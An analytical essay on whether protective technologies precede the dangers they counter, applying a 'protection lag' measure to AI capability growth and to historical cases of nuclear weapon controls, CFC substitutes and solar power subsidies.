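# Whether AI protections arrive before or after the dangers they address

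## What it means for protection to come first

Many technologies create dangers that other technologies reduce, but the two seldom arrive together. People drove cars for decades before most cars had seat belts, and drivers died in crashes that a belt would have let them survive. Artificial intelligence raises the same problem at a faster pace, because the progress that lets an AI system do something harmful can also make a protective tool possible. Which tends to come first, the danger or the protection, and what decides the order?

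The question is vaguer than it looks, mostly because "first" can mean several things, so it helps to define the terms before looking at any cases.

A dangerous capability is something a technology lets people or machines do that could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has yet done it. A gadget that could open every hotel door in a city counts from the day a thief could use it. A protective application is a use of technology that lowers the risk from a dangerous capability. Some technologies provide both, and these are usually called dual-use. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them.

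### Three kinds of protection

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, divide risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg defines the three types in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, which draws partly on that paper. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself so that it does less harm. A defensive technology reduces the harm from the risky technology without changing it. A substitute technology gives people the same benefit in a less risky way.

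For coal power, equipment that captures a power station's carbon dioxide is a safety technology, a sea wall against rising water is a defensive technology, and a solar farm that replaces the station is a substitute.

The line between defensive technology and safety technology is a bit blurry. Sandberg classifies seat belts, crumple zones and airbags as defensive technology, reasoning that they add features without changing the car's basic technology. Someone who thinks of the car as the whole object that leaves the factory would call a crumple zone a safety technology. That seems just as reasonable, and the choice of label makes little difference.

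The more important difference is what each kind needs before it protects anyone. A safety technology has to be built into the risky product, preferably before the product ships. Sandberg remarks that safety technologies often become ineffective when engineers add them late, and repeats the security engineers' rule that security should be built in from the start. A defensive technology can come afterwards and doesn't need the cooperation of whoever made the danger, but it has to reach everyone who is exposed. A substitute has to win customers away from the thing it replaces. A solar farm protects no one if the coal plant next to it goes on burning the same amount of coal. These requirements take different amounts of time to meet.

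### Making AI safe, and using AI to make other things safe

With AI, "protection" covers two jobs that people easily run together.

In one job, the AI system is the hazard, and the protections are mostly safety technologies, such as training methods meant to give a system the goals its developers intended (which the field calls alignment). In the other, the hazard is something else, such as a virus or a flaw in a bank's software, and people use AI against it. We can infer very little about one job from success at the other, because a model that spots a new pathogen early could still be one its developers cannot control.

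Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a research organisation's survey of AI applications that might lower the largest risks, lists automated research into AI safety separately from AI tools for information security and AI monitoring for pandemic pathogens. Automated safety research uses AI to protect against the dangers of AI itself. Sandberg also distinguishes making AI safe from using AI to reduce other risks, and shows where the two connect. Sandberg reports a widely debated argument, made by some people, that a safe superintelligent AI could help with nearly every other global risk and should therefore arrive before, say, advanced nanotechnology. Using AI in this way would depend on someone having already made superintelligent AI safe.

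### Four dates on each side

The claim that the protection against a danger came first is ambiguous, because an invention has at least four dates that matter.

1. Shown to be possible: someone gives a sound reason to think the thing would work.
2. Demonstrated: it works at least once, probably in its inventors' hands.
3. Usable as a tool: people other than the inventors can pick it up and get the result reliably.
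4. In wide use: for a protection, most of the people or systems at risk have it; for a dangerous capability, many potential attackers do.

The gaps between these dates can be very long, and engineering difficulty does not always explain them. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and builders completed most of his device by 1991. Sandberg says the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. If so, the gap of well over a century between the first date and the second had little to do with whether the machine could be built.

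Smallpox is a grimmer example, this time of a gap before the fourth date. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Records describe inoculation against smallpox in China from 1549, and people there may have practised it several centuries earlier, under the Song dynasty. If they did, a usable protection existed before European ships reached the Americas, but it didn't help the people who lived there because nobody had brought it to them.

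The first date is also easy to miss at the time. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. As Sandberg tells it, officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber. A list of new military capabilities made when he published would have left this one out. In any historical case, the later dates are usually firmer than the earlier ones, which somebody has to reconstruct after learning how things turned out.

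### The protection lag

An invented example shows how much the four dates can differ. A gadget can open the electronic locks on hotel doors, and a redesigned lock can resist it. The numbers are months from the day an engineer first works out the new lock's design.

| | Redesigned lock | Lock-opening gadget | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to be possible | 0 | 6 | the lock, by 6 months |
| Demonstrated | 10 | 14 | the lock, by 4 months |
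| Usable as a tool | 18 | 22 | the lock, by 4 months |
| In wide use | 60 | 30 | the gadget, by 30 months |

The lock comes first three times out of four, and its inventors could truthfully say they had the answer before the problem existed. Hotel guests would see it differently, because a thief can buy a working gadget from month 22 and it will open most doors until month 60.

A thief needs only one working gadget, but a lock protects only the door it is fitted to. For the guests, the comparison that matters is therefore between the attacker's third date and the defender's fourth. The time between them is the protection lag, which runs from when attackers can use a dangerous capability to when the matching protection is in wide use. Here it is 60 − 22 = 38 months. Protection comes first, in the strict sense, when the lag is negative, meaning that the protection is in wide use before attackers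 can act.

The lag splits into two parts:

protection lag = rollout time − head start

The rollout time is how long the protection takes to go from usable tool to wide use (42 months for the lock). The head start is how long the usable protection exists before the usable attack (4 months). To eliminate the lag without a faster rollout, the manufacturer would have needed a 42-month head start. It would have had to sell the new lock at month −20, more than two years before anyone had shown that the gadget was possible, and hardly any hotel would have bought it. Alternatively, hotels could have replaced most of their locks within four months, but hotels don't replace locks that quickly.

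If a dual-use tool serves attackers and defenders equally well, and both can get it on the same day, defenders have no head start and the whole rollout time becomes lag. The only ways to shorten that lag are to speed up the rollout or to give defenders the tool before attackers can get it.

Measuring the lag under this definition requires three decisions. The first is how much use counts as "wide use". If half the doors have the new lock by month 60, nine in ten might not have it until month 90, so choosing the higher threshold would lengthen the lag from 38 months to 68. The second is which "attackers" count, since an intelligence service may have had the gadget long before a petty thief could buy it. The third is which protection matches which danger, which is harder to judge when several partial protections each cover some of the cases.

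The lag also measures only how long people stay exposed, not how much harm they suffer in that time. That harm depends on whether anyone attacks and on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of an attack compared with the cost of defending against it.

### What a lag of a few months means in AI

The hotel gadget stays the same for all 38 months, but AI models change in that time, so a lag that would look short in most industries can matter a good deal. Forethought argues that when progress is fast, a small difference in time can mean a major difference in capability, and a small speed-up might reverse the order in which a danger and its remedy appear.

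We can put rough numbers on this using a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

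*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models of the day had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), puts the doubling time at 196 days for the full series, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

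If the horizon doubles every d months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of four months, the length of the tasks models can handle grows by a factor of 2^(8/4) = 4. A defender who designs a protection against models that can handle four-hour tasks, and who needs eight months to get it into wide use, will finish when models can handle sixteen-hour tasks. The factor depends heavily on the doubling time, d. Over the same eight months, it is about 2.4 if d is 196 days and nearly 7 if d is 89 days.

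The formula also works for speed-ups. If task length doubles every four months, releasing a protection one month sooner reduces the task length it has to cope with by a factor of about 1.2, and releasing it six months sooner reduces it by a factor of about 2.8. Forethought guesses that outside effort could bring forward the most commercially attractive AI applications by only weeks or a few months, and neglected ones by many months or even years.

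The factor of 4, from four hours to sixteen, is just within the range METR can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set take a person eight hours or longer, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even this enlarged set as nearly saturated. The next eight months on the same trend, from sixteen hours to sixty-four, would be extrapolation.

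Measurements inside the measured range may also be biased. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers errors in the human times, which would tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction cuts those horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Because the errors would mainly affect the newest models, they would make horizons appear to have grown faster than they did. They would therefore inflate a ratio like 2^(L/d), whereas an error that raised every model's horizon by the same proportion would cancel out. If only the later model's horizon shrank by 30%, the factor of 4 would become 2.8.

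Horizons also differ between domains by orders of magnitude, according to a January note from METR (2026) on the limits of the measure. They are fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A lower starting level would leave the factor unchanged if the doubling time were the same, but that is not a safe assumption. A software trend is decent evidence about a danger that consists of software work, but much weaker evidence about one that requires physical laboratory work.

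Even a perfectly measured factor of 4 would be an increase in task length, not a fourfold increase in harm. It also measures how much the threat grows while the protection stays the same. That fits a lock, or a rule that a company writes once and never updates. It overstates the problem for a protection that runs on AI, if defenders adopt each new model as quickly as attackers do. Whether they do so depends, again, on rollout time.

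People might try to shorten the lag deliberately. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The strategy's defenders and critics disagree largely about why protections came before or after the dangers in actual cases.

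## Nuclear weapons and the controls on them

The danger from nuclear weapons came long before the protections against it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used the discovery to destroy two Japanese cities. Electronic locks on warheads, satellites that watch for test explosions and routine international inspection arrived 17 to 25 years after the bombings.

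The last column of the table counts from August 1945, when the bomb became usable as a weapon.

| Year | Event | Which date it marks | Years from August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Discovery of fission | None yet: nobody had shown that a bomb would work | −7 |
| 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate that an aircraft could carry a uranium bomb | Bomb: shown to be possible | −5 |
| 1945 | Test in New Mexico in July, Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August | Bomb: demonstrated, then usable | 0 |
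| 1946 | American plan for international control fails | Inspection: proposed | 1 |
| 1951 | A reactor produces electricity for the first time | Nuclear power: demonstrated | 6 |
| 1957 | Governments found the International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspection: usable once the agency had rules, in 1961 | 12 |
| 1960 | American engineers develop a coded lock for warheads | Lock: demonstrated | 15 |
| 1962 | First warheads receive the lock | Lock: usable | 17 |
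| 1963 | First satellites built to detect nuclear tests | Satellite detection: usable | 18 |
| 1964 | Planned completion of locks on American weapons in NATO | Lock: in wide use, if on schedule | 19 |
| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | Inspection: wide use begins | 25 |

Electricity from reactors is a benefit rather than a protection, but the spread of civil nuclear power created much of the inspectors' work because power reactors also make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

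### Why the bomb came first

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, had more money than any protective project could have had. Sandberg thinks it probably brought the weapon forward by a decade or more. The project also had a single customer that wanted a few working bombs at almost any price, so it didn't need to persuade anyone else to buy them. Secrecy kept most of the legislators and diplomats who might have drafted controls from learning about the bomb until the public did.

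Even with money and openness, some protections would have had to wait. An engineer can't design a lock for a warhead without knowing how the warhead fires. International control needed the United States and the Soviet Union to agree. The plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946 would have had an international authority run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan had failed by the end of the year.

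Civilian custody of the bombs was an early control that required neither new technology nor a rival's agreement. Congress gave custody to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the commission took over the stockpile in the last weeks of that year, about sixteen months after Nagasaki. In principle, an officer who wanted to use a bomb without orders would have had to get it from civilians.

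The armed forces spent the next decade trying to get the weapons back, arguing that they would need them instantly in a crisis. In 1948 Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that they were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. That argument was much weaker ten years later. The warhead for the Jupiter missile, which entered the stockpile in September 1958, came sealed, and crews only had to monitor its internal pressure every 30 days and check its electrical continuity before mounting it. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, describes these checks in its *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968). By 1959 the Defense Department had full custody of the weapons dispersed to military sites. The lock on the warhead was introduced partly to replace the protection lost through this change in custody.

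The length of the lag depends on the starting year. The locks in NATO were due to be completed in 1964, which was 19 years after 1945 but only five years after 1959, when the military finally held all the dispersed weapons.

### A lock on the warhead

By then some of the weapons were in allied countries, where American soldiers guarded bombs that allied pilots would carry. The Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew asked one sentry what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without permission. The sentry was unsure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. Agnew tells the story in a Sandia documentary, and it appears in the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried enough about such cases to stop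 sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In the Jupiter warhead, it was a coded switch that kept the electrical circuit broken until the crew sent the correct combination, which they could do from a distance. For bombs that couldn't easily take the switch, engineers planned to cover the socket for the arming plug with a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap.

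In a paper attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four possible purposes for a lock on nuclear weapons. In order of difficulty, they were to stop a lone psychotic, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, stop American or allied troops from firing without orders during a crisis, and make the weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully achieve the last purpose, because someone who seized the weapon might bypass the lock given enough time. Preventing that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with.

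Kennedy signed the memorandum on 6 June 1962. He chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, which was to put locks on every American weapon already sent or due to be sent to NATO commands. The work was planned to finish in August 1964.

Officials asked Sandia for a Jupiter version of the lock that April, and by 29 September engineers had fitted the first locks to two warheads. They did this in five months by departing from normal procedure, building parts from development drawings and testing everything they could. They also had a working design to adapt, since Sandia had developed the lock in 1960, according to Sandia National Laboratories' timeline, *1960s*.

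The rest took longer, partly for practical reasons. The weapons ranged from Jupiter missiles to artillery shells, and Wiesner's plan had no lock small enough for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile. The work also needed extra money from Congress and a schedule that considered the politics of treating allied and American units differently. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme that status only in March 1963, nine months after the order. In July 1964, a month before the planned finish, the US Department of Defense (1964) sent Bundy a modified installation schedule with requirements running to 1966. Some of those may have been for new weapons, so the schedule doesn't show how far the original programme had slipped.

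The military also resisted the locks. Commanders feared that a lock might fail, or a code might not arrive, when they had orders to fire. In *When your security is too secure*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2025) adds that the resistance was partly political, because senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Sandberg also blames military resentment for the slow installation. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from resentment and how much from the size of the job. Wiesner had allowed for headquarters to give the code to the American custodian in the field if circumstances demanded, which would leave the weapon as ready, and as exposed, as it had been without the lock.

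### The eight zeros

The best-known story about these controls is that the secret code was 00000000. It comes from Bruce Blair, who served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, according to the National Park Service. Minuteman is an American long-range missile kept in underground silos. Blair (2015) claimed that until 1977 crews could unlock their missiles only if a panel was set to eight zeros, and that all the crews knew this.

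The Air Force denies this. It told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Maggelet (2019), in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*, objects that the panel has only six code wheels.

Blair's documents make the denial hard to accept as it stands. In the June 1973 manual, as Blair quotes it, the wheels were normally set to eight zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for dialling in anything else. The March 1978 edition has such a step and gives the normal setting as "P7" repeated six times. That would fit a panel with six wheels, so Maggelet may be describing the panel that replaced Blair's.

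Where the code was kept matters more than its digits. Blair also quotes the Air Force's official history for 1977, which describes the removal of the enable code from the underground control centres. Crews must therefore have had the code until then, and a code kept beside its lock does little to stop the people in the room. Minuteman missiles had first gone on alert in October 1962, so an effective code came about fifteen years after the weapon. In August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the missile until a feasibility report was ready.

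According to the official history, the change eventually came because the Air Force wanted to save money with fewer crews and let one officer sleep on duty, which weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other. Bellovin instead credits Blair's complaints to Congress. Both may have contributed.

None of this shows that anyone set the locks on warheads in Europe to zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that Blair's original account mixed up the permissive action link, which sits inside the weapon, with the Minuteman panel, which controlled the missile's launch. Sandberg, citing Blair, repeats the story as one about permissive action links, but the evidence for that version is much weaker.

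### Inspectors and satellites

Nuclear safeguards address the danger that a government will turn civil nuclear material into bombs. They mainly detect this rather than physically prevent it. A plant's operator reports how much plutonium or enriched uranium it holds, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check those reports against measurements, with help from seals and cameras. The aim is to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material, about 8 kilograms of plutonium by the agency's estimate, before anyone could make a weapon from it. Other governments then have to act.

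The Non-Proliferation Treaty extended inspections from particular reactors to all nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons. Inspectors are much less effective when they don't know the material exists. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and its extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1997 model agreement gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

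With nuclear test detection, part of the protection arrived before the danger it was meant for. American aircraft were already collecting airborne dust when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, and debris from the explosion revealed the test within days. Detection did not prevent the test, but it became valuable later, when governments were willing to limit testing and needed a way to catch violations.

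The Vela satellites belonged to that later stage. Sandia and Los Alamos developed the satellites' instruments during a voluntary pause in testing, which the Soviet Union ended in September 1961 with a day's notice. The first pair was launched on 17 October 1963, a week after the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect. Unlike locks, the satellites needed almost no rollout, because each could watch a large part of the world as soon as it was in orbit. They couldn't detect underground tests, which the treaty still allowed.

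### The time that scarce material bought

Nuclear weapons have never reached the fourth date, wide use among potential attackers, though protection seems to have failed to keep up when judged by the earlier dates. In 1963 Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and nine have nuclear weapons now.

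Physics made nuclear weapons much easier to control. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, costly plants that are hard to hide, which also makes a ban easier to police. Sandberg calls this luck, because nobody knew in advance that a chain reaction couldn't be set off with household ingredients. Governments failed to keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict materials and key equipment. For most countries, inspection therefore came into wide use before the bomb did, so the lag was negative, although it was 25 years when measured from the first country to get the bomb.

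The need for expensive plants only partly explains why nuclear weapons haven't spread further. Many countries that could have afforded the plants chose not to build a bomb, often because an ally that had one protected them, and Sandberg thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law. But political pressure takes time to work, and there would have been very little time if people could have made the weapon in a kitchen.

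### Are retaliation and missile shields protection?

A second-strike force is one that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, such as missiles on a submarine that the enemy can't find. The United States sent its first missile submarine on patrol in 1960, eleven years after the first Soviet nuclear test. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) points out that people can call such a force obviously defensive, since its purpose is to dissuade anyone from using nuclear weapons, or obviously offensive, since it lets one country devastate another. Which description fits better depends largely on the owner's doctrine and on how easily the force could strike first.

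The best argument for a nuclear force that can survive an attack is that it gives leaders time. A president whose missiles would survive can wait to see whether a warning is a false alarm, rather than fire at once to avoid losing them. That protects against a rival's surprise attack and against panic. It does not prevent theft or an unauthorised launch, and it adds weapons that somebody has to control.

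A missile shield may be the more dangerous of the two, though it sounds more innocent. Nielsen's example is Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, which was meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts objected that it would make an American first strike more likely. To see why, suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one has a shield that can stop 100. If its rival attacks first with everything, 900 warheads get through. If the shielded country attacks first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads, the shield can stop all 100 that remain. The shield is therefore much more useful to its owner in a first strike than in waiting to be attacked. The rival can see this too, so it has a reason to build more missiles or to fire sooner.

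The argument is weaker against a small arsenal, because the same shield could stop all 20 missiles of a minor nuclear power without a first strike. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting missile shields. They wanted to avoid the cost of a race in interceptors, but they may also have accepted that a shield could make war more likely. The United States withdrew in 2002, citing the threat from smaller powers.

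## Replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels

Nuclear controls had to contend with governments that wanted the weapon for its destructiveness. People used ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels to get cold food and electricity, and would accept these from another source at the right price. Sandberg cites the replacements for both as good examples of substitute technology. In both cases, though, industries had grown up around the harmful product, and for many uses the replacement cost several times as much.

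In 1928 chemists working for General Motors identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, as safer replacements for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction doesn't use it up.

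### Spray cans were the easy part

Cosmetic and household sprays produced about half of the world's ozone-destroying emissions in 1974, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), an account by people who worked on the later treaty. Replacements already existed. Companies could use hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper, or sell pumps and roll-on sticks. American customers boycotted CFC sprays, and SC Johnson abandoned them in 1975. Almost every American company had followed by the time regulators banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. The ban was easy to pass because substitutes were already available.

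The ban held down CFC use for only a few years. Most European companies kept filling spray cans with CFCs, and growing sales of refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than made up for the American cut.

Those growing uses had no cheap replacement. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified several candidate chemicals by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too costly. Manufacturers expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021), a study of patents and scientific articles, reports that manufacturers gave up the research around 1981. A new American administration opposed regulation, scientific reports had lowered the predicted ozone loss, and no customer would have paid the higher price voluntarily.

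### DuPont's change of mind

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. The discovery of this "ozone hole" revived the demand for regulation, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause. In 1986 DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumption they tried, and that September the company endorsed international limits.

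DuPont also had a commercial reason to support restrictions on CFCs. They had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, and their price had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere, and Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's interest in this helped shape the treaty.

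Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a company couldn't escape the limits simply by moving to one. In March 1988, company officials said replacements for the key uses, mainly refrigeration, were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had already introduced some replacements for foam food packaging and circuit-board cleaning, the newspaper reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

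By then scientists had firm evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone, and DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. They tightened the rules again in 1992. Dugoua (2023) points out in a later version of the study that the first cuts were fairly cheap because companies could leak less, recycle more and use the substitutes that were ready. Each round of cuts gave companies a reason to develop substitutes for the harder uses, and those made the next round less expensive.

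DuPont had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants by the end of 1989, sold its first blends in 1991 and was making eight by the end of 1994, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. Chemists had patented some of the underlying compounds in the 1930s. Turning them into usable refrigerants took roughly sixty years, partly because it required toxicity tests and factory design, but for most of that time nobody had a reason to do the work.

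### How much the rules brought forward

Some commentators say that substitutes were readily available before Montreal, which would mean the treaty only ratified a change already under way. Dugoua tested this by comparing counts of American patents that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes with counts for 28 industrial air pollutants. The pollutants have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone, and their patent counts had followed a similar trend before 1987.

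Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in about five patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. That method counts a patent once for every substitute it names, and many patents name several. When Dugoua counted each patent once and compared the total with a weighted average for the other chemicals, the increase was about 135%. The smaller figure, though still large, seems safer to quote.

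The rise in patents was gradual and became statistically significant only in 1989, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished research. European producers had suspected DuPont of doing so in 1986. But a company with a finished invention had strong reason to patent it before a rival did, as soon as the treaty created a market, and that would have caused a sudden jump in patents.

The comparison works less well for separating the treaty's effect from the effects of other events around the same time. The proof that CFCs were to blame came within months of the signing, and Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. To check whether consumer pressure explained the rise in patents, Dugoua looked at substitutes that don't go into consumer products and found a similar rise. DuPont, however, expected strict American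 rules if there was no treaty. The evidence that regulation led to the new refrigerants is therefore stronger than the evidence that this treaty was necessary.

Patents on 14 chemicals also don't cover most of what replaced CFCs. By Andersen and colleagues' count, only about 15% of the uses of ozone-destroying chemicals had switched to other fluorine compounds by 2017. In the rest, people had found a different technology, contained the chemical or done without it. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or solder them so that they needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont's replacement fluid.

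### The replacements did harm too

The first chemical substitutes were mostly HCFCs, which contain hydrogen and less chlorine than CFCs but still destroy some ozone. HCFC-22, which American regulators quickly approved for foam food packaging, does no more than a fifth of the ozone damage of the CFC it replaced and causes about a sixth of the warming. DuPont defended HCFCs as a necessary temporary substitute and warned that even the threat of a ban would discourage investment in them. In 1990 Congress still voted for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, and the 1992 changes to the treaty brought HCFCs under international control.

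The next group, HFCs, contain no chlorine and do almost nothing to ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. In 1988, before regulators had approved HFC-134a or anyone was producing it commercially, car makers jointly announced that they would adopt it. The promise gave chemical companies the confidence to build factories early, but it also committed a whole industry to a gas that governments agreed to phase down in the 2016 Kigali Amendment.

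Even so, the switch was worth making. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and a study that Andersen and colleagues cite estimated that phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals avoided warming equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010. A substitute that does a sixth of the damage is worth adopting immediately, as long as someone keeps working on a better one.

### Solar power and the experience curve

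Governments restricted CFCs and largely left industry to find replacements. For fossil fuels, they mostly paid for a replacement, solar power, while leaving the fuels on sale.

They had to pay for a long time because solar panels became cheap mainly as manufacturers made more of them. The experience curve describes this pattern:

unit cost = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is the total quantity ever produced, Q₀ is the quantity at the starting point, C₀ is the unit cost at that point, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of Q, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, Q is 1,024 times Q₀ and the unit cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of C₀.

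The curve also shows how much someone has to spend before the substitute can compete. Suppose solar power costs 100 per unit when total output is one unit, and fossil power stays at 25.

| Doubling | Units built during it | Solar cost per unit at the end | Total extra cost compared with fossil power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 80 | 63 |
| 2nd | 2 | 64 | 92 |
| 3rd | 4 | 51 | 127 |
| 4th | 8 | 41 | 162 |
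| 5th | 16 | 33 | 180 |
| 6th | 32 | 26 | 128 |

The extra cost per unit is highest at the start, but the total bill is largest in the fifth doubling, when solar power costs about a third of its original price. A government that judged the programme by its annual bill might well cancel it then, just before the subsidy became unnecessary.

### Who bought the expensive panels

Space programmes were the first buyers of solar cells, which they used on satellites from 1958 because almost nothing else could power a satellite for long. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and Japanese governments paid for research, and the American government also bought panels in batches to test them. They mostly feared running short of oil, and climate change became an important motive later. In 1994 Japan began subsidising rooftop systems, at first paying about half the cost.

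Germany paid for much larger volumes. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. By the mid-2010s, payments to solar owners came to roughly €10 billion a year, before subtracting the value of the electricity. Customers paid through a surcharge on their bills. Spain offered a similar guarantee and became the largest market in 2008, before its government capped the scheme. China gave cheap credit to its panel factories, many of which were built to supply European buyers, and introduced a national guaranteed price in 2011.

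Solar is now often the cheapest type of new power plant. In 2024, solar power cost on average 41% less than the cheapest fossil alternative, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) release *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025). In 2025, its average cost was $44 per megawatt-hour (IRENA, 2026). More than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity were added that year, close to two-thirds of it in China, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*.

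However, the fall in cost has slowed. PV Tech's *IRENA* (2024), a trade-press report on the agency's earlier figures, also gives $44 for 2023, down 90% since 2010. Solar panels need batteries to fully replace a gas plant that runs at night, and batteries are still getting cheaper quickly. The installed cost of a four-hour system fell by close to 30% in 2025.

### What would have happened without the subsidies

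The evidence for solar power is weaker than for CFCs because there is no comparison group of similar technologies that went without support. The experience curve is also inconclusive. Total output grew roughly exponentially, so a cost that fell with each doubling of output would look much the same as one that fell by a fixed percentage each year regardless of purchases. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so some of the relationship comes from lower prices raising output. Sandberg lists other contributors to falling costs, including standardisation and improvements that spill over from similar products.

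Even taken at face value, the curve can imply that losing a large share of the world's solar panels would have had only a modest effect. Germany had about a third of the world's solar capacity in 2012. Without those panels, and with nothing else changed, total output would have been two-thirds as large and the cost about 14% higher. Capacity was then doubling about every eighteen months, so the world would have reached the same cost less than a year later.

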